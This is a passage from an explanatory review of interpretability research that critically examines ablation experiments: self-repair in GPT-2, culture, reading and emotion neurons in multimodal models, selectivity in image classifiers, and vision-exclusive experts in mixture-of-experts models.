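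Gong and colleagues report results that fit the backup account. GPT-2 small completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and three attention heads contribute heavily to that answer. The correct name leads by 2.57 points, and removing all three heads reduces this lead by only 0.28. Removing them together with eight backup heads identified in earlier research does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

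A backup that does nothing in the intact model looks exactly like an irrelevant component when researchers ablate it alone. Gong and colleagues therefore rank each component by how much its effect grows once the original heads are gone:

$$\text{growth}(u)=\text{effect of removing }u\text{ without the original heads}-\text{effect of removing }u\text{ with them}$$

They tested how well this ranking places the known backups above other heads, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.941, while the best ranking based on the intact model, a version of attribution patching, scored 0.665. When they ablated the 16 matched sets of three heads instead of the original three, the score was only about 0.40, so the backups responded to the loss of the original heads rather than to damage in general.

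Ahmad and colleagues favour the counterweight account and tested it on neurons as well as heads. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the answer. Instead of deleting these neurons, Ahmad and colleagues changed their signal gradually, along the dose scale, and measured how other components responded. Between the original and the reversed signal, the contribution $E$ of a component $r$ followed a nearly straight line:

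$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\,\lambda$$

Of 81 components that the central neurons could influence, 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of these, which makes them counterweights. They were already responding in the intact model, and an ablation only removed what they were responding to. The contribution of a backup that switches on at some point would have stayed flat and then risen. Ahmad and colleagues chose the components because their output vectors were related to words for truth and falsehood, so the proportion of counterweights may be different among other components.

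Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the changes examined, compared with the 30% that Rushing and Nanda estimated. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because removing a signal shortens the residual stream, but swapping it for its opposite may not.

Ahmad and colleagues also examined the GPT-2 circuit with the backup heads. Seven of the ten heads they could test there followed the straight-line rule, and all seven were counterweights. They therefore regard the supposed backup behaviour as the release of existing opposition, which conflicts with the account by Gong and colleagues. Ahmad and colleagues accept that true backups may exist in other settings, and both accounts might be right about different components.

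All of this evidence comes from text-only models. In CLIP, Gandelsman and colleagues found that ablating a whole layer's neurons had a surprisingly small effect. They attribute this to self-repair, but their comparison doesn't distinguish backups from counterweights.

If ablating a set of dog neurons has no effect, researchers can hold the later components at their original outputs and repeat the test. If accuracy now falls, those components had been compensating. Gong and colleagues did this with the heads their method had identified, and the correct name's lead in the model's output shrank sharply. If accuracy still doesn't fall, it becomes more plausible that the model doesn't use the neurons for this task, although other neurons may already have been supplying the same evidence. Rushing and Nanda note that some later components perform worse after an ablation, so a large drop in accuracy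 can overstate the removed neurons' own contribution.

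## What happened when concept-selective neurons were switched off?

Three recent studies switched off neurons selective for cultures, written words and emotions in the decoders of generative models. In each study, the ability related to the switched-off neurons declined more than other abilities did. The average loss ranged from about one percentage point to more than 25, and each result has a different weakness.

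### Twenty-five cultures

For each of 25 cultures, Zhao and colleagues switched off the top 1% of decoder neurons and tested the model on the questions for all 25. When they switched off the Irish neurons, for example, they counted the result on Irish questions as the matching effect and the results on the other 24 cultures as side effects.

In one question, the researchers showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B a picture of tilgul, an Indian sesame sweet, and asked at which of four festivals people typically eat it. The model chose the right festival, and still did after they switched off random neurons. When they switched off the neurons selected with LAPE or ConAct, it chose a wrong one.

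The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, first for the matching culture and then for the other cultures. The random neurons were the same for every culture, so they have only one figure per model.

| Selected by | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Pangea-7B | LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | −0.2 | +1.0 | −0.5 |
| LAP | +1.0 / +1.1 | +1.0 / +0.9 | −2.5 / −2.7 |
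| LAPE | +0.6 / +0.6 | −0.7 / −0.4 | −4.4 / −4.4 |
| MAD | −4.6 / −1.3 | −4.2 / −1.3 | −1.5 / −0.5 |
| ConAct | −5.5 / −0.6 | −4.3 / −0.7 | −1.4 / −0.6 |

In Qwen and Pangea, switching off the neurons selected with ConAct mostly affected results for the culture they were selected for. In LLaVA, the effect on the matching culture differed from the effect on the others by only 0.8 points with ConAct and 0.9 with MAD.

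The LLaVA results also show why the other cultures are needed as a control. Removing the neurons LAPE chose for the matching culture caused a loss of 4.4 points, compared with 0.5 for random neurons, but removing those it chose for any other culture did just as much harm. If Zhao and colleagues had tested only the matching culture, LAPE would have looked like the best method for this model. Since LAPE makes its final choice by how often neurons fire, its sets for Ireland and Japan probably contain many of the same neurons. Some of these may be needed for any answer, like the few units whose removal disables LLaVA-1.5.

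Zhao and colleagues' first preprint described the same figures as percentage changes relative to the intact model, but the final version defines them as differences in percentage points. Averaged over the 25 cultures, the intact Qwen answers about 57% of the test questions correctly. (The paper gives this average as 64%, but the accuracies it lists for the cultures average 57%.) A loss of 5.5 points lowers Qwen's accuracy to about 52%, whereas a relative loss of 5.5% would lower it to 54%. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so Qwen lost about a sixth of its advantage over guessing.

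For 22 of the 25 cultures, the test has only 100 to 203 questions, so 5.5 points is about 5 to 11 questions. With ConAct, 12.6% of Qwen's answers to questions about the matching culture changed, for better or worse. From this flip rate, a rough estimate of the 95% margin of error for a culture with 150 questions is 4 to 6 points, so an average-sized effect in a single culture could easily be chance. Averaged over all 25 cultures, the margin shrinks to about one point, so the average losses in Qwen and Pangea are very unlikely to be chance, but the small gap in LLaVA might be.

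Results for individual cultures need particular caution. The largest losses that Zhao and colleagues mention for ConAct in Pangea were 11.3 points for Romania and 8.6 for Ireland, or 17 and 14 questions, but the largest of 25 noisy results will usually exaggerate the true effect. When they split India into six language groups and repeated the experiment in Qwen, removing a group's neurons changed the score on that group's own questions by anywhere from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 4. The gain was for Marathi, where Qwen answered four more of the 101 questions correctly. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such gains may come from removing misleading features, but with so few questions, chance is at least as plausible.

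A change in answers also doesn't necessarily mean the model has lost knowledge. Removing the neurons selected with LAP changed about 17% of Qwen's answers but raised its accuracy by one point. Many of Qwen's answers may have been only slightly more probable than the alternatives, so almost any large disturbance could have changed them.

The random control in this study is fairly weak because it is a single set of neurons, drawn from the whole decoder without matching the layers of the selected neurons. Zhao and colleagues wrote in the preprint that a layer-matched set had given comparable results, but they gave no figures, and the final version doesn't mention this check. The neuron sets for other cultures are a better control because the researchers selected them with the same score.

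The strongest objection is that the neurons may respond to words rather than to the picture. The activation counts covered the answer options as well as the picture. Names such as "Rakshabandhan" remain in the English translation, so a neuron that fires on pieces of Indian names could count as an India neuron even if it doesn't respond to the picture. Switching off that neuron might then make the model worse at telling the options apart, not at recognising the sweet. Repeating the test without the pictures, or with the picture and a neutral question, would help distinguish these explanations. Without such tests, the results show that the neurons matter for questions about a country, but not that they recognise its culture in photographs.

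The final version makes more cautious claims than the preprint. In the abstract, "causal tests" became "diagnostic tests", and the "minimal" effects on other cultures became "limited" ones. The preprint's conclusion said that culture neurons were consistently concentrated in certain layers. In the final version, Zhao and colleagues say that the distribution depends on the model and the score, and acknowledge that specific targeting is difficult in LLaVA. They also dropped the suggestion that LLaVA stores cultural knowledge more diffusely, which the experiment had not tested. But they still describe selective damage as consistent across all three models, which the LLaVA results hardly support.

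### Inducing a reading deficit

Honarmand and colleagues (ICLR 2026) wanted to imitate dyslexia in Qwen2-VL-72B. They showed the model real and invented words from ROAR, a screening test for people, with each word presented as an image. They used 400 of these words to find the set of neurons whose removal brought accuracy below 65%, and tested the result on another 100.

They compared reading with two other abilities. One test consisted of 12 Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the model has to complete a pattern of shapes. In the other, known as the Kempler test, the model chose which of two pictures matched a sentence. The table shows the changes relative to the intact model, in percent:

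| Test | Word-selective neurons removed | Random neurons from the same layers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Real or invented word | −32 | −21 |
| Pattern puzzles | No significant loss | −21 |
| Matching sentences to pictures | +10 | −13 |

Accuracy on the 100 new strings fell below the 65% threshold when Honarmand and colleagues removed the word-selective neurons, but not when they removed random ones. When they drew random neurons from the whole network, without keeping the same number in each layer, the model often wrote nonsense or nothing.

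They interpret this as a deficit specific to reading. However, removing random neurons did about two-thirds as much damage to reading as removing the selected ones. The difference was larger in the other two tests, where only removing random neurons did harm. So the selected neurons may be only somewhat more important for reading than average neurons, but much less important for understanding pictures. The selection method would make this outcome more likely, because it selects neurons that respond less to faces and objects than to words.

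The puzzle test is also very small, with 12 items worth 8.3 percentage points each. Honarmand and colleagues averaged the results over 20 runs, but they used the same puzzles each time and varied only the sample of images used to select the neurons. Their statistical test therefore shows that removing the neurons did not reliably lower the score on these 12 puzzles. It can't show how the model would do on other puzzles, and the absence of a significant loss doesn't prove that reasoning was intact.

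The model's mistakes also raise doubts about whether it had trouble reading. Shown the invented word "hus", it replied that "hus" was a real noun meaning "husk". It called "creat" a verb and "che" a type of cheese. In these cases it had read the letters correctly but misjudged whether they formed an English word. Other replies were empty, consisted of Chinese characters, or repeated "the image of the". The researchers list these types of error without saying how common each was, so part of the measured loss may come from broken output. A useful test would be to type the same strings into the question instead of showing them as images. If the model still failed, the deficit would not be specifically visual.

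#### Why this layer type, this size and full removal?

Honarmand and colleagues also removed units from the attention output of the vision encoder, from the network that connects the encoder to the decoder, and from the attention output of the decoder. In all three, the puzzle score fell faster than the reading score. They therefore chose the decoder's MLP blocks, the only place where removing units selectively damaged reading.

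This choice may make the selectivity look stronger than it is. Even if removing units affected reading and puzzle-solving about equally in all four types of layer, random variation could make one type seem to affect reading more than puzzle-solving. The researchers had only 12 puzzles, so they must have used the same ones to choose the layer type and to show that reasoning was spared. A new set of puzzles would make a fairer test. Still, Honarmand and colleagues found the same pattern in two other models, Molmo-72B and Pixtral-12B, where reading fell and the puzzle score did not change significantly.

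The result also depends on how many neurons were switched off. As the researchers switched off more, reading declined steadily, while the puzzle score fell only once the set was larger. The 6.89% set is in the range where reading has already declined but the puzzle score has not. The difference between the two tests is real, but it could be partly because telling real words from invented ones is a more fragile task.

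They also multiplied the neurons' activations by factors between −2 and 4. Only a factor of 0 reliably produced the selective deficit. Other factors either had a negligible effect or made the model incoherent. At a factor of 3.25, for example, the model produced long strings of numbers and fragments.

Partly reducing the neurons' activations could have no visible effect even if the neurons matter. Suppose the right answer leads by 3 points and the selected neurons supply 4 points of its score. Halving their activations cuts the lead to 1, so the answer stays the same. Removing them entirely puts the right answer 1 point behind, and the model gives the wrong answer. Measuring the lead as well as accuracy would reveal this gradual effect. Results from negative factors are harder to interpret because these factors can push the gate far below zero, while the Swish function never goes below about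 −0.28.

The comparison with dyslexia is weaker because the neurons had to be switched off completely. In people with dyslexia, the visual word form area is typically smaller or less active, but not completely inactive. Milder reductions in the model, which would resemble this more closely, had little effect.

#### Sounds, fonts and brain scans

Honarmand and colleagues then tested whether the model's errors resembled those of dyslexic readers. They used two kinds of strings from an earlier experiment with people. Some sound like real words, such as "beaf" for "beef", and others have the letters of a real word in the wrong order, such as "golve" for "glove". The model lost 8% on the strings that sound like words, and its drop on the others was not statistically significant. The researchers describe this as a phonological deficit, a problem with the sounds of words.

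This evidence is weak. The result for letter order narrowly missed significance (p ≈ 0.06), and finding a significant loss in one group but not in another doesn't show that the two losses differ. Strings that sound like real words often look like them too, so "beaf" could be difficult for either reason. In Honarmand and colleagues' own analysis of the human data, dyslexic readers did worse on both kinds of string, by 9% and 6%. The researchers who collected those data concluded that the deficit concerned spelling, not sound.

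The font results have a similar problem. After the ablation, the model was less accurate with Papyrus than with Arial, but more accurate with several other fonts, including Comic Sans and OpenDyslexic, which was designed for people with dyslexia. The intact model showed no significant differences. Honarmand and colleagues suggest using such a model to design better fonts. However, *The effect of a specialized dyslexia font, OpenDyslexic, on reading rate* (Wery and Diliberto, 2016) found that the font improved neither speed nor accuracy for pupils with dyslexia, compared with Arial or Times New Roman.

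*Dyslexia and Fonts* found that a different font, EasyReading, did help. Dyslexic children read 1.58 syllables per second with it and 1.42 with Times New Roman, an improvement of 11%, but other children also read 10% faster. The gain in accuracy was more specific to dyslexia, with mistakes falling by 25% among dyslexic children and 13% among the others. The evidence on special fonts is therefore mixed, and for OpenDyslexic the altered model seems to differ from real readers.

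To compare the model with the brain, the researchers used its activations on videos to predict activity in the visual word form area of people who had watched the same videos. Small sets of word-selective neurons predicted this activity better than random sets of the same size, but the advantage disappeared once the sets exceeded about 1.25% of the units. Honarmand and colleagues reasonably explain that the most selective neurons carry similar information, so adding more of them helps less than adding varied random ones. However, the set whose removal caused the reading deficit is more than five times as large as the largest set that outperformed random neurons. The comparison therefore supports a link between the brain region and only the most selective neurons in that set.

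### Angry faces and angry voices

Xiutian Zhao, who led the culture study, also led *Emotion Across Speech and Faces* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which used ConAct to find neurons for anger, fear, happiness, sadness and a neutral expression. The study covered three models that accept images, speech and text: Gemma-4-12B, MiniCPM-o-4.5 and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. The researchers selected the top 0.5% of decoder neurons for each emotion, once from photographs of faces and once from recordings of speech.

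Each selection of neurons used 100 examples per emotion that the model had recognised correctly. The test used 300 other faces and 150 other recordings per emotion. The model chose from five options in random order and replied with a letter, so a neuron that merely promoted the word "angry" or a particular letter would not explain the results.

Besides setting the neurons' gates to zero, the researchers multiplied them by 1.5. As a control, they averaged the results from five random sets, which they drew from the whole decoder without matching layers. The table gives the changes in accuracy on faces, in percentage points:

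| Model (original accuracy) | Removed: matching emotion | Removed: other emotions | Amplified: matching emotion | Amplified: other emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B (60.5%) | −25.8 | +2.5 | +16.5 | −4.6 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 (64.0%) | −10.3 | +0.8 | +4.1 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B (48.6%) | −10.4 | +0.3 | +3.0 | −0.9 |

Removing or amplifying random neurons changed accuracy by at most 1.1 points. The effects on the matching emotions were much too large to be chance. Gemma's accuracy, for example, fell by 25.8 points, which means it misclassified almost 390 more of the 1,500 faces. The effect was less clearly specific for neutral faces than for the other four categories. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model may recognise a neutral face by ruling out the other emotions.

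It is less clear what these neurons do. Perhaps removing the anger neurons makes the model less likely to choose "anger" for any face, without impairing its ability to recognize angry ones. This could produce almost exactly the pattern in Gemma. Suppose that a model is shown 100 faces for each of the five emotions and labels 60 angry faces and 40 others as angry. After the ablation, it gives that label to only 35 angry faces and 15 others. Accuracy on anger falls by 25 points. If ten of the 25 other faces no longer called angry are now labelled correctly, accuracy on the other emotions rises by an average of 2.5 points.

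The amplification results also fit this explanation. Amplifying the neurons for one emotion raised accuracy on that emotion but lowered it on the other four. Average accuracy on faces across all five emotions changed by less than half a point in each model. The models apparently became more likely to choose the amplified emotion, not better at telling emotions apart. When the researchers removed the speech neurons from MiniCPM, its average accuracy on speech even rose by about 0.3 points. A table of which emotions the model confused with which, before and after each intervention, would help to separate changes in how well it distinguishes emotions from changes in how often it gives a particular answer.

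The selection method also can't distinguish neurons that track the face from neurons that track the answer, because the researchers used only correct answers. In every example of anger, the face was angry and the model was about to choose "anger", so a neuron that responds to either could get a high score. Recording the neurons on fearful faces that the model mistakes for angry ones would help tell them apart. A neuron that tracks the face should then behave as it does for fear, while one that tracks the answer should behave as it does for anger.

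#### What transfer between faces and speech can show

Zhao and colleagues also removed the neurons selected from speech while the model looked at faces, and the reverse. The table gives the loss on the matching emotion in percentage points:

| Model | Faces, face neurons | Faces, speech neurons | Speech, speech neurons | Speech, face neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 25.8 | 18.1 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
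| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 10.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 10.4 | 7.2 | 11.7 | 7.3 |

Switching off the transferred neurons caused 52% to 78% of the loss caused by switching off neurons selected for the same kind of input. Amplifying them also had the expected, though smaller, effect in all three models. This is good evidence that the selected neurons do more than detect frowns or a raised voice, since the photographs and recordings came from different datasets and share no visual or acoustic features.

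The result is weaker evidence that the models recognise emotions in faces and voices through a shared perceptual process. Both tasks end with a choice between the same five emotions, so neurons that help select the answer "anger" would affect both, even if the models perceived emotion in faces and voices separately. Zhao and colleagues found the selected neurons mainly in the middle and later layers, and they accept that the late ones may combine evidence about the emotion with the decision. A task that depends on emotion but requires a different kind of answer, such as whether two people in a picture feel the same way, would be more informative.

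The speech results are also weaker because the models recognised only 27% to 37% of the emotions in speech, compared with 20% for guessing. If MiniCPM either knew the answer or guessed evenly among the options, about two-thirds of its correct answers were lucky guesses, and the researchers used those correct answers to select its speech neurons. A lucky guess of "anger" and a correctly recognised angry face have mainly the answer in common. Switching off these neurons still affected the model's recognition of emotions in faces, which is another reason to suspect that they have something to do with choosing an answer.

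The sets of neurons for the same emotion in faces and speech overlapped more than the sets for different emotions, but the overlap was still small. Yet more than half of the effect of switching off neurons transferred between faces and speech. Either losing the few shared neurons causes most of the damage, or different neurons contribute to the same later computation. Switching off the shared neurons and the rest separately would show which.

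### How sparse are the sets?

The table compares the three studies. Culture and emotion figures are changes in percentage points, and reading figures are relative changes. The culture figures are for ConAct, and the emotion figures are for the neurons and tests based on faces. The neuron counts come from the selected fraction and the size of each decoder. The emotion study doesn't give the decoder sizes of Gemma and MiniCPM.

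| Concept and model | Fraction removed | Neurons removed | Matching ability | Other abilities | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culture, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1% | 5,300 | −5.5 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Culture, Pangea-7B | 1% | 5,300 | −4.3 | −0.7 | +1.0 |
| Culture, LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | 1% | 4,600 | −1.4 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Reading, Qwen2-VL-72B | 6.89% | 163,000 | −32% | Puzzles: no significant loss; sentences: +10% | Reading: −21%; puzzles: −21%; sentences: −13% |
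| Emotion, Gemma-4-12B | 0.5% | Not given | −25.8 | +2.5 | −0.3 |
| Emotion, MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 0.5% | Not given | −10.3 | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| Emotion, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.5% | 2,700 | −10.4 | +0.3 | −1.1 |

None of these sets is sparse enough for a person to examine its neurons one by one. In Qwen2.5-Omni, each emotion's set averages about 95 neurons per layer. The reading set has about 2,000 neurons in each of 80 layers, with roughly 4 billion weights in total, more than many complete language models have.

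Much smaller sets might have done similar damage. In the culture and emotion studies, the researchers tested only one set size, so a few dozen neurons might account for most of the damage and the other thousands for almost none. Honarmand and colleagues increased the size step by step, but they always added neurons in order of selectivity, so they may have missed a much smaller set of neurons far down the ranking that matter more for reading.

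## Does a strong response mean that the model needs the neuron?

A model can handle a concept just as well without a neuron that responds perfectly to that concept. It can also need a neuron that responds to nothing in particular. Two invented networks show how this can happen.

In one network, neurons E and F are duplicates, active on every picture of a dog and on nothing else. Each adds 4 points to the score for "dog", while the score for "wolf" is always 3. The model still answers "dog", by 4 to 3, if one of the neurons is removed, but it answers "wolf" if both are.

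In the other network, neuron G has an activation of 5 for every picture, and a later layer multiplies the evidence for each animal by that number. If a picture gives 2 points of evidence for "dog" and 1 for "cat", the final scores are 10 and 5. Although G isn't selective, setting it to zero makes every score zero, so the model can only guess. The model needs G to be on, but G carries no information about the picture, so mean ablation would leave it at 5 and change nothing.

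### The dispute over image classifiers

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, compared selectivity with importance in three image classifiers. One was a small network for handwritten digits, one an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and one a 50-layer network for ImageNet. They scored each unit by

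$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation on its top class and $\mu_{-\max}$ its average over all other classes. A unit that averages 3 on its top class and 1 on the rest scores 0.5. E and F would score 1 if dogs were a single class, and G would score 0.

They then set units to zero one at a time and measured how much the network's loss, or overall error, rose on the test images. In the digit network, a unit's selectivity was almost unrelated to the rise in loss (a rank correlation of 0.095). In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to raise the loss less. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective units raised the loss no more than removing unselective ones.

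Depth could explain part of the negative correlation. Selectivity rose from layer to layer, whereas removing a unit did more damage in the early layers, so pooling all the layers can produce a negative correlation even if no single layer has one. When Morcos and colleagues looked at each layer separately, they still found the negative relationship in early layers of the CIFAR-10 network, but they found no relationship in later layers.

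They concluded that highly selective units might be harmful, and that studying them might be a misleading way to understand a network. They also noted that they had measured selectivity for classes, not features. This matters for concept neurons because a concept can span several classes. Six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes are animals and four are vehicles. A unit that responds with 10 to every animal and 0 to every vehicle detects animals perfectly, but its selectivity score is only 0.29, because the measure compares one animal class with the other nine classes, five of which also activate the unit.

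In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied that overall performance can hide large losses on individual classes. One of their examples was a unit that responded to beds, in a version of AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Since each class makes up 1/365 of the test, a loss of 23 points in one class lowers the overall figure by only 0.06 points.

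Removing other units had similar effects to removing the bed unit. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. The largest drop was 50 points, for waterfalls. With 365 classes, the largest drop could be large by chance, so Zhou and colleagues also removed random mixtures of units. This did less damage to the worst-affected class, which suggests that the losses reflect something about individual units and not just the large number of classes.

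They confirmed that removing more selective units did less damage to overall accuracy, but found that it did more damage to the class that suffered most. Selectivity didn't reliably predict which class that would be. A simple predictor based on each unit's selectivity for every class picked the right one for 38% of units in networks it hadn't been trained on, which is far better than guessing among 365 classes.

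In *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020) removed individual units from a late layer of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. Removing more selective units tended to increase overall error less (a correlation of −0.43). They then examined 597 units that were more selective than the median and whose removal reduced overall error. Removing one of these units typically made the network worse on the unit's preferred category and better on the others.

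The improvement on other categories is unsurprising because Kanda and colleagues chose units whose removal helped overall. The loss on the preferred category is more informative because this selection didn't guarantee it. But both effects could also occur if the units made the network more likely to give one answer regardless of the picture. This is also a possible explanation for the results with emotion neurons.

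"Unselective" was a relative term in this study. Kanda and colleagues' example of an unselective unit had a selectivity of 0.71, which means that it responded about six times as strongly to its preferred category as to the average of the rest. The median unit had a selectivity of 0.90, which corresponds to a ratio of 19. The study therefore shows that somewhat less selective units are more important for overall performance than extremely selective ones. It doesn't show that units like G are important in these layers.

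### Training networks with less selectivity

Removing a unit from a finished network can't show whether the network had to develop selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, therefore changed the training itself. They added average selectivity to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\text{training loss}=\text{classification loss}-\alpha\times\text{average selectivity}$$

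A negative $\alpha$ penalises selective units and a positive one rewards them. In ResNet18, a convolutional network trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, setting $\alpha$ to −1 lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. At −3, selectivity was 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the penalty. In two networks trained on CIFAR-10, lowering selectivity did not improve accuracy but did little to reduce it. One of them lost about 2% accuracy when its average selectivity fell by a factor of 20, almost to zero.

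Rewarding selectivity was harmful in all three networks. Even the smallest reward reduced ResNet18's accuracy, and the largest brought it down to about 25%.

A network might have avoided the penalty by moving its selectivity from single units to combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective linear combinations and found that these also became less selective, except in the last two convolutional layers, where their selectivity hardly changed. The networks may still have represented classes selectively there, but across several units instead of in one.

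This result shows that a network can learn to classify images with few selective units. A network trained normally may still depend on the selective units it has, which is what the ablation experiments test. Leavitt and Morcos also tested only convolutional classifiers, and say their findings might not carry over to other tasks.

Morcos's and Zhou's groups both found that removing one unit barely affects overall accuracy, and that selective units are not especially important by that measure. They disagreed about which measure should decide whether selective units are worth studying. Zhou's measure seems clearly better for a claim about a concept, because nobody expects a bed detector to help recognize waterfalls. The culture, reading and emotion studies all follow Zhou's approach by testing the matching ability separately.

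Kanda and colleagues found a clear negative correlation in a late layer, whereas Morcos and colleagues found none in late layers. Kanda and colleagues suggest that different architectures or training methods may explain the difference. The suggestion that selectivity is harmful has only partial support, because reducing it improved ResNet18 but not the other two networks that Leavitt and Morcos trained.

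### Redundancy and degeneracy

Leavitt and Morcos also warn that redundancy, as with E and F, can hide a single unit's importance. Redundancy differs from self-repair because F doesn't have to change when E disappears.

Degeneracy means that different parts of a system can produce the same result in different ways. Suppose that a model can identify a dog from its face, using one set of neurons, or from a kennel in the background, using another. If the face neurons are removed, the model can still identify the dog in pictures that include a kennel, but it might fail on pictures taken at the beach, with no kennel.

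Redundancy is easier for studies of concept neurons to handle than contextual clues. If neurons E and F both respond strongly to dogs, a ranking by selectivity would put both near the top, and removing all the top-ranked neurons would remove both. But the model might also use a kennel in the picture to recognize a dog, and the neurons that respond to kennels might never make the list, since they respond whether or not there is a dog. To find out whether the model needs the neurons that respond to dogs' faces, a researcher would need test pictures without such clues.

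Searching for every redundant pair isn't practical, because the decoder neurons of Qwen2.5-VL-7B form about 141 billion pairs. The search could also miss some redundancy, since the model might have ten copies of a function instead of two.

Training affects how redundant a network is. Dropout randomly switches off some units at each training step, which tends to reduce the network's reliance on any one of them. Morcos and colleagues reasoned that a network could withstand these losses just by copying the same information into enough units. In their experiments, networks trained with dropout on digits with random labels continued to perform well until the fraction of units removed exceeded the fraction dropped in training, and then deteriorated quickly.

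Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to the last convolutional layer of their place classifier. The network's overall accuracy was only 2% lower, but removing a single unit from that layer now did much less damage to the worst-affected class. A single-unit test could therefore find important units in one network and almost none in another that performs nearly as well.

Neuroscientists have faced similar problems for much longer. Young, Hilgetag and Scannell (2000), in *On imputing function to structure from the behavioural effects of brain lesions*, simulated damage to the network connecting the thalamus and the cortex. They applied the usual rules for inferring what a damaged structure does, and every rule readily assigned functions to the wrong structures.

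Many researchers treat double dissociation, in which removing neuron K impairs only task 1 and removing neuron L impairs only task 2, as especially strong evidence, but it doesn't show that either neuron performs the task. For example, earlier layers might work out whether a picture shows a dog or a cat, while K only passes on the result "dog" and L the result "cat". Removing K would then impair the recognition of dogs and removing L the recognition of cats, although neither neuron does the recognising.

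A researcher has to know what K is connected to in order to tell whether it is a relay or a detector. Young and colleagues conclude that knowing the connections is necessary but not enough. They had more success with a simple network model of orienting, the behaviour of turning towards something. They could work out which structures contributed to which functions by combining lesion results with a formal description of the network.

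### High, low and random units

*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether functional localizers find units that language models need for reasoning. The arithmetic localizer contrasted 100 sums of numbers between 100 and 200 with 100 sums of numbers up to 20. The localizer for theory of mind, the ability to understand what other people believe, contrasted ten stories about someone's false belief with ten about an outdated photograph.

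For each localizer, they calculated a t-statistic for every unit, then zeroed the top 1%, the bottom 1% or a random 1%. They repeated the random choice 15 times per model. The units were coordinates of each transformer block's output, not MLP neurons.

In 11 language models tested on text, removing the top units did not reduce accuracy significantly more than the controls did on any of the three theory-of-mind benchmarks. On MATH, a collection of mathematics questions, removing the bottom units reduced accuracy significantly more than removing either the top units or random ones. On all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, removing the top arithmetic units reduced accuracy more on average than removing the top theory-of-mind units.

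Jamaa and colleagues tested five vision-language models from the Llama-3.2 and Qwen2.5-VL families, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. The benchmarks were MathVista, which has mathematical questions about pictures, and MMStar, which covers perception and reasoning more broadly. Again, removing the top units did not lower accuracy significantly more than removing bottom or random units.

With only five models, this is weak evidence that the three kinds of unit are equally important. In a paired t-test with five pairs, the average difference must be at least 1.24 times the standard deviation of the differences to reach the usual 5% threshold. The test could easily miss a moderate effect that varied between models. The localizer also used written sums, which have little to do with many of the picture questions in MMStar.

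The damage from the bottom units may be less surprising than it seems. Jamaa and colleagues describe these as the units with the lowest activation for the task, but selected those with the lowest t-statistics. A strongly negative t-statistic means that a unit responds more to easy sums than to hard ones. Such a unit is also selective, in the opposite direction, and may well be useful for mathematics. A unit that doesn't distinguish the two conditions has a t-statistic near zero and belongs in neither the top nor the bottom group.

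The contrast may also cancel out the ability it is meant to locate. A unit that helps with addition in every sum would respond similarly to 7 + 5 and 143 + 128, so it would get a t-statistic near zero. The localizer would instead favour units that respond to larger numbers or longer words. Jamaa and colleagues recommend a wider range of stimuli, including multiplication, division and logic puzzles. Their results are good evidence against assuming that any localizer finds the units a task needs. A better contrast might still work, as the word localizer did to some extent for reading.

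### Experts that process images but aren't needed

In mixture-of-experts models, we can also ask whether a strong response means that the model needs a whole MLP block, called an expert. For every token, a router chooses a few experts in each layer. *Lit Up but Not Needed* (Ge, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied three recent models: Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, Kimi-VL-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. Qwen3-VL has 48 layers of 128 experts, and its router chooses eight experts per layer for each token.

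Ge and colleagues called an expert vision-exclusive if its share of the expert choices for image tokens was more than ten times its share for text tokens, and also above an equal share among all experts, which is 1/128 (about 0.78%) in Qwen3-VL. An expert with 2% of the image choices and 0.1% of the text choices qualifies, but one with 2% and 0.5% does not.

They found 727 vision-exclusive experts in Qwen3-VL, 144 in Kimi-VL and 123 in Gemma-4. The 727 made up 11.8% of Qwen3-VL's experts and accounted for 24.8% of expert selections for image tokens, but only 0.6% of those for text tokens. From these figures, one might expect Qwen3-VL to need these experts for vision.

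Yet removing all 727 vision-exclusive experts lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on average. The tests included small objects, fine details, hallucinated objects and text in pictures. The results were similar whether Ge and colleagues sent the affected tokens to their next-best experts or kept the original routing and set the experts' output to zero. Removing random sets of 727 experts lowered accuracy more, by 2.4 points on average over the five main tests. This is probably because Ge and colleagues drew the random experts from outside the vision-exclusive set, so many of them also processed text.

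The vision-exclusive experts received slightly more of the image patches that showed the object than of the background patches, and their outputs were about as large as those of other experts. But the model didn't depend on these experts to process those patches.

#### Removing experts only at some positions

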